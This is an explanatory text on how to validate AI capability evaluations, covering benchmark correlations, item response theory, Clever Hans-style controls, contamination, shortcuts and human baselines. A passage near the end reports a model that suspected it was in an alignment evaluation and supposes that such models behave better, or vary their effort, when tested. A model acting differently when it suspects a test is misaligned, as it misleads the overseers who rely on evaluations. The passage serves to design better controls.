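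### What 56 benchmarks turned out to measure

Desai and colleagues applied this reasoning to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 on safety. They could not build the full matrix because nobody had designed these benchmarks as a set. Instead, they grouped benchmarks whose creators described similar targets and tested whether benchmarks within a group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks from different groups.

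They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the typical one, and four on which the ranking seemed to depend on obeying the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The formula assumes no ties. If five models finish in the same order on two benchmarks, except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

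Capability benchmarks mostly correlated with others in the same group, but they correlated just as strongly with those in other groups. Excluding summarisation, which did stand apart, the average correlation within groups equalled the average between groups to two decimal places. Models' ranking on a knowledge benchmark could therefore be used to predict their ranking on a reasoning benchmark about as well as their ranking on another reasoning benchmark could.

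By contrast, safety benchmarks in the same category, whether bias, refusing harmful requests or detecting unsafe content, often agreed weakly with each other, and some pairs ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Desai and colleagues note that a concept such as bias may have several dimensions, so this disagreement does not prove that the benchmarks were poorly built.

#### The check on individual questions

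Rankings discard a lot of information, so the researchers also analysed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply right or wrong. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form, the probability that model m answers item i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ))

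where θₘ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is 0.5. When ability exceeds difficulty by 1, it is about 0.73, and when ability exceeds difficulty by 2, about 0.88.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict the hidden answers better. The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

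Modelling reasoning and knowledge benchmarks with separate abilities instead of a single one raised the AUC by only 0.011. The gain was slightly larger, 0.016, even for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a difference when there is one. For example, separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for benchmarks of refusal, which reward turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal, which penalise turning down harmless ones. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, which a single ability cannot describe.

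More elaborate versions of item response theory also estimate how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones. As *Position* (2025) points out, two models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates because they miss different items. A report that one model is "more able" should therefore specify whether this means more correct answers or a higher estimate from a particular formula. These analyses also need the answers to individual questions, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing them for this reason. Outsiders can then check whether a benchmark behaves like a measure of one ability or partly reflects artefacts such as formatting.

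#### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues then asked whether a shared concept or a shared scoring format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate. The formats were multiple choice, short answers marked by exact matching, and free answers judged by another language model. In a regression that included both factors, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. These coefficients indicate how much each factor adds when the other is held constant, and are not themselves correlations. When the researchers grouped the formats into just two categories, benchmarks judged by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a stronger correlation.

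Format and concept overlap heavily in these data, because the benchmarks with a language model as judge all concern refusal or over-refusal. One of the few benchmarks that separate the two is a multiple-choice test of refusal, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests and not with other tests of refusal. It would take several more such cases to be confident that format matters more than concept in general.

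The bias benchmarks provide better evidence. Several score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. But the correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between gender scores from different benchmarks. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average correlation between different benchmarks of the same bias was at most 0.28, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they measure the same thing. Models that are biased about gender may well be biased about race too, but that would explain only the high agreement within a benchmark.

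The method can also identify individual benchmarks that are mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that one cannot tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 percent range 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from this collection in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a new model's better score there might show only that it reasons better.

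#### How far the results reach

Most findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, and when they replaced the default judge with another model. They also list reasons for caution. The groups are loose because benchmark creators often describe their targets vaguely. The reasoning group, for example, contains school mathematics, puzzles from a law school admission test and everyday scenarios to complete. The item response analysis assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, which is surely untrue of some. Weak agreement is also not always a fault. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for instance, combines five signs, including pulse and breathing, that need not go together.

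The test conditions may also have made it harder to separate reasoning from knowledge. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers generally limited answers to five tokens (words or parts of words) and told models to reply with only a letter, so most of the models could not write out their reasoning. A reasoning question answered this way may depend more on recall than it would in normal use.

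The most important caveat is that a single general factor may drive scores on nearly everything. The 53 models include one with half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a trained network, and one with 685 billion. Large models tend to beat small ones at both reasoning and knowledge, and this alone makes the two correlate. Suppose that reasoning and knowledge scores each correlate 0.8 with the size of the model, and 0.7 with each other. The correlation that remains among models of equal size is

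(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Two abilities that looked almost the same would turn out to be nearly unrelated. Desai and colleagues did not make this kind of correction but suggest it for future work.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did take model size into account, using results from a public leaderboard of open models. The standard statistical models that psychologists use for human abilities produced one dominant factor, which appeared to mostly reflect size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and scores depend on abilities and measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity, and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error. Reasoning and knowledge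 may therefore be separable after all, though no one has yet analysed Desai and colleagues' data this way.

A general factor describes differences between models, not the range of what any one model can do, so even a strong factor cannot show that a model is general. If every model lacked long-term memory, their scores on a memory test would all be near zero, the test would correlate with nothing, and the general factor would look as strong as before. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the related point that tests correlate only when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the test-takers' scores. A correlation study can therefore easily miss an ability that all current models lack.

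### Nomological networks and the problem of circularity

Checking whether tests agree as they should requires a theory of which ones ought to be related. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network. They illustrate it with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, its scores should be related to career aims and social class, but they are related to neither. Together, these results fit anxiety and not ambition, though no single correlation is enough to show what the test measures.

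*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* adapts this to language models in four steps. The researcher writes down the network, builds a benchmark for each narrow task in it, checks whether scores across many models correlate as the network predicts, and resolves any conflicts. The starting point is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used. In people, reasoning correlates with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Models that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory would conflict with this network.

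Such a conflict could mean that the reasoning test is bad, that the memory test is bad, or that reasoning in machines does not depend on memory as it does in people. The data alone cannot show which. The paper recommends suspecting the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. This is sensible for now, but if machine abilities are organised differently from human ones, a researcher who always blames the test will never discover it.

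Denny Borsboom proposed a different account of validity, in which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. This standard is hard to meet for language models, since researchers have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours, such as addition, to mechanisms inside them. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of the score. Their approach is easier to apply but helps less in deciding what "reasoning" means. Researchers can combine these accounts by using a network to define the ability, Kane's approach to check each use of the score, and causal evidence where they can get it.

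Networks are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) write in *Measurement to Meaning* that AI constructs lack an explicit network. AI researchers cannot simply copy psychology, because few psychologists test such networks either. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that this leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

This leads to circular validation, in which a designer shows that a new reasoning benchmark agrees with an older one that was never shown to measure reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that few if any benchmarks have been validated, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks instead of treating any one as the standard. This reduces the dependence on a single bad test, but a whole group can share a flaw. For example, if every reasoning benchmark rewards familiarity with exam questions, they will all agree for that reason.

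Cronbach and Meehl thought that researchers could escape this circularity, and gave the thermometer as an example. People first judged temperature by touch, and they trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved better than touch in ways that did not depend on touch. Different observers got the same reading, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. Now we believe the thermometer when it disagrees with touch. Intelligence tests had a similar start. People first trusted Alfred Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers' judgements, and psychologists later trusted it over the teachers.

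A reasoning benchmark needs comparable support from sources other than benchmarks. One source is experiment. For example, a researcher could further train a model with public parameters on facts about an imaginary country. The model's score on a quiz about that country should rise, while its score on a reasoning test should barely move. If both rose equally, at least one test would be suspect. Another source is the errors models make. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if students lose marks on a mathematics test mostly by misreading the questions, a low score does not show that they are bad at mathematics. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend sorting a model's errors by type to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability or from something else. Researchers can also check whether models succeed at tasks outside any test.

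### What a partly validated test can support

Validity is a matter of degree, and even a wide range for it is more informative than calling a test valid or invalid. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate such a range. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores does not reflect creativity as defined. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical problem that requires some creativity, then creativity would account for between 36 and 84 percent of the variation. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the practical problem might overlap for some reason other than creativity.

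Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim instead of the test. They ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on textbook algebra, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about and, if not, whether inferring the claim from the result depends on an intermediate construct. The larger the gap between the measurement and the claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* presents the same approach to policymakers, who often have to judge claims about tests they did not design.

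Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score is direct evidence that a model can answer such questions, provided that the questions cover those subjects fairly. Claiming that the model can answer graduate-level science questions in general also requires evidence from other formats and subjects. Claiming that it has general reasoning ability requires construct validity, meaning evidence that the test measures that ability, which is difficult to establish. A claim about prediction avoids most of this difficulty. If GPQA scores reliably forecast results in doctoral qualifying exams, a university could use them to predict those results without knowing whether GPQA measures reasoning, knowledge or a mixture.

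For the learning test, claims of increasing breadth would need roughly the following:

| Claim about the system | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It learned these 40 invented games | Accurate scoring and a test before the rules were given |
| It can learn games of this kind | Random sampling from a described range of games |
| It will learn a company's procedures | Evidence that game scores predict success with such procedures |
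| It learns as well as a typical adult | Tests of other kinds of learning, evidence that the scores do not mainly reflect reading or memory, and results from people |

A tester who has evidence only for the claim in the second row can still publish a useful result, as long as the headline does not make the claim in the fourth row.

The kind of flaw also determines whether success or failure is more informative. If the test covers only part of learning, success does not show that the system can learn in general, but a clear failure shows that it lacks at least one kind of learning. If the test includes an unrelated difficulty, such as a forty-page rulebook, success is more informative, because a system that succeeds has both coped with the rulebook and learned the game, whereas one that fails may only have struggled with the reading. A tester trying to refute the ten-faculty claim about Astra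 would therefore have to work hardest at removing unrelated difficulties, while OpenAI would have to work hardest at covering the whole of each faculty to support the claim.

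## Ruling out other explanations of a score

Even a carefully built test can have confounds. Researchers who study animals and infants list other ways a subject could have produced the same behaviour, then design a control condition for each, a version of the test that differs in one respect. Their standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

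### Clever Hans

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He also seemed to read, spell, know the calendar and pick out the wrong note in a chord. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with a counting frame, carrots and bread. Thousands of people, including professional trainers, watched Hans, and none of them spotted a signal.

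That September, thirteen men investigated Hans, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* states that they found his abilities genuine. But their report, reprinted in Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), addresses the narrower question of whether anyone was using tricks.

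The members had good reasons for deciding that nobody was deliberately signaling to Hans. Several of them each watched a different part of von Osten's body, and the circus manager, who knew how trainers cue animals, saw nothing. Hans also answered other people correctly when von Osten was away. The members concluded that unintentional signals of any familiar kind were absent too, and many people took this to mean that Hans could think. One of the members' tests was evidence against this. A man gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, asked Hans to calculate with it. In five trials, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. In two of those trials the man had told Hans to repeat the number, so the members could blame a misunderstanding, and their report still cited the test in support of the verdict.

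Oskar Pfungst, a colleague of Stumpf's, spent the autumn changing one condition at a time.

| Task | Correct with the condition in place | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals (condition: the questioner knows the answer) | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two whispered numbers (condition: the questioner knows the answer) | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Tapping a number in large blinders (condition: Hans can see the questioner) | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 |

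In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. In the blinder test, Pfungst had Hans wear the blinders whether or not the questioner stood in view, so discomfort could not explain the difference in his accuracy.

A control that only partly blocks a rival explanation can make that explanation look false. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peeked. Hans got 72 percent of these right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans saw nobody. Had Pfungst done the same, he would have concluded that Hans answered about half the questions correctly (34 of 64) without seeing the questioner, and he would have wrongly ruled out vision.

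Von Osten theorized that Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their heads, and he ran controls to test this. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, and all 28 right when he left it a way through. Pfungst repeated the tests and got correct answers with the ear-muffs on, even when he did not think of the question. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Ideally, then, whoever runs or scores a control should not know which result to expect.

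Pfungst eventually saw that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly at the right number, which stopped it. He then deliberately produced wrong answers. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. Earlier controls had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and this one showed that the questioner's movement alone could determine his answer.

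Animal researchers still forget to control for cueing. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) complained after another journal review that too many papers pass without proper controls.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a puppet show. A circle with googly eyes tried to climb a hill and failed. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. They also ran controls for simpler explanations, such as a liking for upward movement, and in these the infants showed no clear preference.

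Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, proposed a rival that those controls had missed. The climber bounced briefly when it reached the top, so infants might simply like whichever puppet went with the bouncing. They varied when it bounced:

| The climber bounces | Choice if infants like helpers | Choice if infants like bouncing | What infants chose |
|---|---|---|---|
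| After being helped | Helper | Helper | Helper |
| After being hindered | Helper | Hinderer | Hinderer |
| After both | Helper | No preference | No preference |

The first row shows the original experiment. Both explanations predict the same choice in it, so testing more infants could not have distinguished between them.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She concluded that the gaze caused the preference, and that infants might not have recognised what the climber in the 2012 version was trying to do. Later, the preference itself began to look doubtful. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the study with Hamlin's advice, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.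 With a sample that small, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34 to 66 percent, which excludes the nearly unanimous preference found in 2007 but not a modest one. In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories tested many more infants and found no significant preference.

By then, psychologists had argued for over a decade about why infants prefer helpers, without large-scale evidence that they do. Whether they do is still not quite settled. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a later study, found a preference using a scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of where they reached. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews a decade of multi-laboratory studies, concludes that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of current methods. An AI evaluator can much more easily check whether a surprising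 score repeats, and should do so before trying to explain it.

### Listing the rivals

Mitchell drew six principles from cases like these and also published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Evaluators should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in nonhumans (a monkey that appears to smile is terrified). They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and design controls for the alternatives, which Mitchell considers perhaps the most important principle. They should vary the test items, be curious about the mechanism behind an answer, and distinguish performance from competence. They should also analyse failures and take negative results seriously.

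To list rival explanations, it helps to follow an item from the training data to the score and ask at each point what else could have produced the answer. For the card-game test of learning, the list might begin like this:

| Rival explanation | Control condition | Result if the rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| The system met a similar game in training | Newly invented games of equal difficulty | The score falls |
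| The legal move is usually the longest option | The same games with options of equal length | The score falls |
| The system follows a wrong rule that often gives the right move | Positions where the two rules disagree | It fails in those positions |
| The system knows the move but botches the answer format | Any clear answer counts | The score rises |
| The system acts differently because it suspects a test | The same game inside what looks like ordinary use | Its behaviour changes |

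Someone who doubts the result should add to the list of rival explanations, since the designers of the puppet show did not think of the bouncing. A difference between two harnesses can also be a rival explanation.

### Remembered answers

Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. The developer can search the data for them, but outsiders usually have to test the model on items it cannot have seen, either by holding some back when they publish a test or by writing new ones.

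The ARC puzzles illustrate both methods. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles, published 800 and kept 200 private. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the private puzzles to the company's servers, so after one such test they are no longer secret from the developer, even if the public still hasn't seen them.

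*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 public puzzles and 50 new ones written for the study. To pass a puzzle, a model had to use the puzzle's rule in five ways, such as writing a program for it and repairing a faulty example. The models passed 21 to 58 percent of the public puzzles but 1 to 8 percent of the new ones. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

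Contamination is an obvious possible explanation for the drop. Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public puzzles, as did o3, a predecessor of GPT-5.4. But the researchers estimate that the new puzzles are also harder. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it, and they did not formally measure how people do on either set. The drop therefore reflects both novelty and difficulty, in unknown proportions. GSM1k controlled for difficulty better, because its creators matched it to GSM8K on human solve rate. The 50 new puzzles are now public too, so they will be a poor check on any model that trains on them.

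New test items also do little to rule out near-memorised answers. A model may never have seen a question but have seen enough similar ones to work out the answer from them, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. For example, a word problem about a baker with only its numbers changed is still very similar to problems the model may have seen. To check for approximate retrieval, the tester has to change something that the similar questions have in common.

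*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that changed the symbols used to write ARC puzzles. Models usually receive an ARC grid as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and so on. The code is arbitrary, so replacing 0 with an exclamation mark and 1 with a question mark leaves the puzzle the same. GPT-5.2 solved 77 and 81 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in two runs with digits, and 63 and 67 percent with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23 percent to about 15 percent.

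The researchers suspect that training on ARC made the model too accustomed to the digits, though they call the experiment preliminary. Models may also read rows of punctuation less accurately than rows of digits, whatever they trained on. An easy way to check would be to ask the model to copy grids in both codes. If it makes more copying mistakes with symbols, part of the drop comes from reading.

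### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature of the test items that lets a system answer correctly without the ability being tested. Evaluators usually control for shortcuts by altering the items so that relying on the shortcut leads to a different answer than using the ability.

Letter-string analogies are one example. If abc changes to abd, then ijk should change to ijl. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-3 was better than people at such problems. A model might solve them by working out that the last letter moves one place along the alphabet, or by relying on the many alphabetical sequences in its training data. Martha Lewis and Mitchell therefore invented counterfactual alphabets, in which some letters trade places or symbols replace the letters. If the alphabet runs i, j, k, x, m, the correct answer becomes ijx, and an answer of ijl suggests that the model is relying on the ordinary alphabet.

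People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while the GPT models did substantially worse on the altered ones. Without the human comparison, the models' drop could have meant only that an unfamiliar alphabet makes the problems harder for anyone. The models are several generations old, so the experiment's design is now more useful than its findings.

Sometimes the tester can calculate the score a shortcut would get. In one part of the *PotARCin* test, a model judges whether each of five pairs of grids follows the rule, and it passes the puzzle only if all five judgements are right. About 71 percent of the pairs are invalid, so a program that always answered "invalid" would pass 16 percent of the new puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 19 percent and MiniMax M2.5 passed 14 percent. Neither score is evidence that the model can tell valid pairs from invalid ones, as Beger and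 colleagues acknowledge.

The choice of wrong answers also affects the score. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47 to 71 percent of wrong pairs based on human mistakes. They accepted only 3 to 24 percent of wrong pairs that a computer had made by matching a grid with the solution to a different grid. A test using only the computer-made pairs would have made the models look much better at recognising the rule.

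A model's mistakes can reveal a shortcut even without a control test. *Embers of autoregression* showed that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This pattern results from its training to predict the next word, and an overall accuracy figure would not have shown it.

### The right answer by the wrong rule

A system may also get the answer right by following a rule that happens to work on the items in the test. Beger and colleagues looked for this using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple grid tasks, each about one idea such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the finished grid, then classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong.

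In one task, the intended rule is to return the colour in the middle. Claude proposed finding the least frequent colours, sorting them by code number and returning the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right grid, but only by luck.

When their grids were right, models stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time and people about 90 percent, according to Mitchell's summary. The detailed results are 73 percent for o3, 72 percent for Gemini, 80 percent for Claude and 91 percent for people. The models received the tasks as text and could run code. On the grids alone, o3 scored slightly higher than people, at 76 percent compared with 73 percent.

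The comparison is less secure than it looks. Beger and colleagues could not classify 19 percent of the rules that people gave for correct grids, and they left these out of the 91 percent figure. If all of those rules were wrong, the human figure would be 74 percent, close to o3's. People also saw coloured pictures rather than digits, so number codes could not distract them. Beger and colleagues concede that nobody has tested people on the digits, but reply that they are challenging the inference from high scores on digits to humanlike abstraction. The study does weaken that inference.

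A model's stated rule may also differ from the method it used to produce the grid. The two matched in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined, so the rule is a reasonable clue to the method but not proof of it. A model also does not have one fixed method. When the researchers ran 48 tasks three times, each model gave the same type of rule every time on only 54 to 56 percent of them. The models date from 2025, and later ones may well choose different rules.

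*PotARCin* extends the evidence to early 2026 with a different method. It tests whether a model has grasped a rule by setting five tasks beyond filling in a single grid: writing a program for the rule, judging examples, inventing a new example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public puzzles, the models' scores for passing all five tasks were 25 to 52 points lower than their scores for the usual single grid. The ranking of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 was the worst of the five models at filling in grids, but it passed all five tasks 39 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for MiniMax M2.5.

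Unreliability alone can produce a large drop. A model that passed each use 85 percent of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵), even with no deeper misunderstanding, so Beger and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent for testing one use five times. Without the task of inventing an example, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 percent. Most of the failures on these puzzles therefore seem to come from unreliability, which repeating an ordinary test would also have found.

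The researchers put more weight on another result. When a model wrote a correct program for a puzzle's rule but answered a different question about the same puzzle wrongly, its answer agreed with the program only 21 percent of the time. They call this direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But a wrong answer will almost always disagree with a correct program, so a low figure was nearly inevitable. Each question also went to a fresh session, so the model may have found the rule in one session and missed it in another. GPT-5.4 passed 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in the next, but only 146 in both. To show a contradiction, a tester would have to ask the model to state the rule and apply it in the same session.

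### Failures that hide an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (what a subject does on a test) from competence (the underlying ability). Low scores therefore need controls as much as high ones do.

The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that infants this young do not know the toy still exists. Many later researchers disagreed. The infant may know that the toy is there, but forget to look for it or be unable to coordinate the movements needed to get it.

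Hu and Frank found a similar problem in language models in 2024. The probabilities that several fairly small models assigned to sentences showed that the models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they did badly when a task required them to make the judgement explicitly.

When o3 received the ConceptARC tasks as pictures instead of text, its score fell from 76 percent to 29. It often misread the size of the grid, and a single misplaced cell makes an answer wrong. The share of tasks on which it stated the intended rule fell much less, from about 57 percent to 40. Gemini showed a wider gap with pictures, getting 6 percent of grids right but stating the intended rule on 24 percent of tasks. Someone who looked only at the grids would have badly underestimated both models' grasp of the rules.

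Blaming a failure on the test's format requires as much evidence as any other explanation. A company could blame any failure on the format, just as von Osten blamed some of Hans's mistakes on the horse's mood. Testers can check the explanation by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the ability appears. If a model fails a long office task and its developer says it merely misread the spreadsheet, the tester can supply the same figures as text. If the model still fails, it probably has some other problem. If people will use the system with spreadsheets, the original failure counts against it as a product whatever the second test shows.

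### Subjects that know about the test

Psychologists use the term reactivity for changes in behaviour that occur because subjects know they are being studied. To guard against this, Pfungst and his colleagues told von Osten and Schillings, an explorer who often exhibited the horse, that they were measuring how fast Hans tapped. In fact, they were timing people's head movements and Hans's tapping with stopwatches to check that the movements came before he stopped. If the two men had known this, they might have held their heads still.

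Evaluators cannot easily test current AI models without the models suspecting it. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance by giving it a chance to deceive someone. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. On a test of ability, it might make more or less effort than it does for a customer.

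Suspicion does not prove that the behaviour changed, so the tester needs a comparison. Runs in which the model did not voice suspicion make a weak comparison group. At a suspicion rate of 96 percent, there would be only about 40 of them in 1,000, they might involve unusual tasks, and a model can be suspicious without mentioning it. A better design gives the same task in two settings, one artificial and one built from real files and conversations, and checks that suspicion is lower in the second. If it is equally high in both, the control has failed in the same way as the small blinders, and the tester can report only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

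### When to stop

A determined sceptic can always think of another explanation for a score. After the developer rules out memorised answers, the sceptic can suggest near-memorised ones, then shortcuts, then some shortcut that nobody has identified. If evaluators had to rule out every conceivable alternative before accepting a claim, they could never accept any claim about AI or about people.

Evaluators can reasonably expect sceptics to justify the controls they ask for. A rival explanation deserves a control if the sceptic can explain how it would produce the observed scores and name a feasible condition in which it predicts a different result. The bouncing-climber explanation met this standard, but the claim that a system only imitates reasoning does not unless the sceptic also says where the imitation will fail. The same standard applies to developers who want to explain away a failure.

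It also matters how much of the score a rival explanation could account for. Suppose a system scores 20 points above the median adult on the card games, but only 16 points above on newly invented games of equal difficulty, with a range of uncertainty from 12 to 20. Memory then accounts for at most 8 points of the original lead, leaving at least 12. If a shortcut could also account for 8 points, the two together might leave only 4, so the tester should run one version of the test that removes both. Testing can stop when the remaining rival explanations could not change the conclusion even in combination. It should resume if someone proposes a new explanation that meets the standard, as Scarf and colleagues did five years after the original puppet show.

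The importance of a rival explanation also depends on the claim. Burnell and colleagues' ten-faculty framework does not cover how a system reaches its answers, so an unintended rule would count against Astra only if it led to wrong answers on tasks that the claim covers. The same rule would be a serious problem for a claim that a system reasons as people do, even if every answer were right.

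## Comparing AI systems with people

The rewritten claim about Astra compares it with "the median adult in a described sample", so someone has to recruit and test those adults. The result, which researchers call a human baseline, depends on which people take the test, how hard they try and what help they and Astra may use.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the claim is about human-level or human-like performance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from human-like performance, which also means making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things. A system that solves equations by a method no person would use can be human-level without being human-like. Most claims about AGI are about human-level performance.

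### DeepMind's protocol

For each of ten faculties, the framework of Burnell and colleagues ranks an AI system among adults who do the same unpublished tasks. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, and some tasks should be easy for people but hard for AI systems.

The human comparison group should be a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school diploma). Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability, but they also want the results to be relevant to real situations, which often require knowledge people acquire at school. Where many adults left school early, the education requirement probably makes the median harder to beat.

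The AI system and the people it is compared with get the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. If the system can search the internet, so can the people. The same tool may still help one side more than the other, since a tool for running code is of little use to someone who has never programmed. An evaluator can measure this difference by testing both sides with and without the tool. Other differences are unavoidable. For example, a language model receives text directly, whereas a person has to read it. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

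A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring it to match the best person tested, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems. They also announced a public contest, with $200,000 in prizes, to build the missing tests.

### Which people the system has to beat

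Suppose that educated adults' scores on a 100-point reasoning test follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, so about two thirds of them score between 48 and 72. Suppose also that people who use this kind of reasoning at work have a median score of 78.

| Comparison | Score to beat | System scoring 72 | System scoring 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 60 | Above | Above |
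| Median professional | 78 | Below | Above |
| 99th percentile of adults | 88 | Below | Above |
| Best of 100 adults | about 90 | Below | Above |
| Best of 1,000 adults | about 99 | Below | Below |

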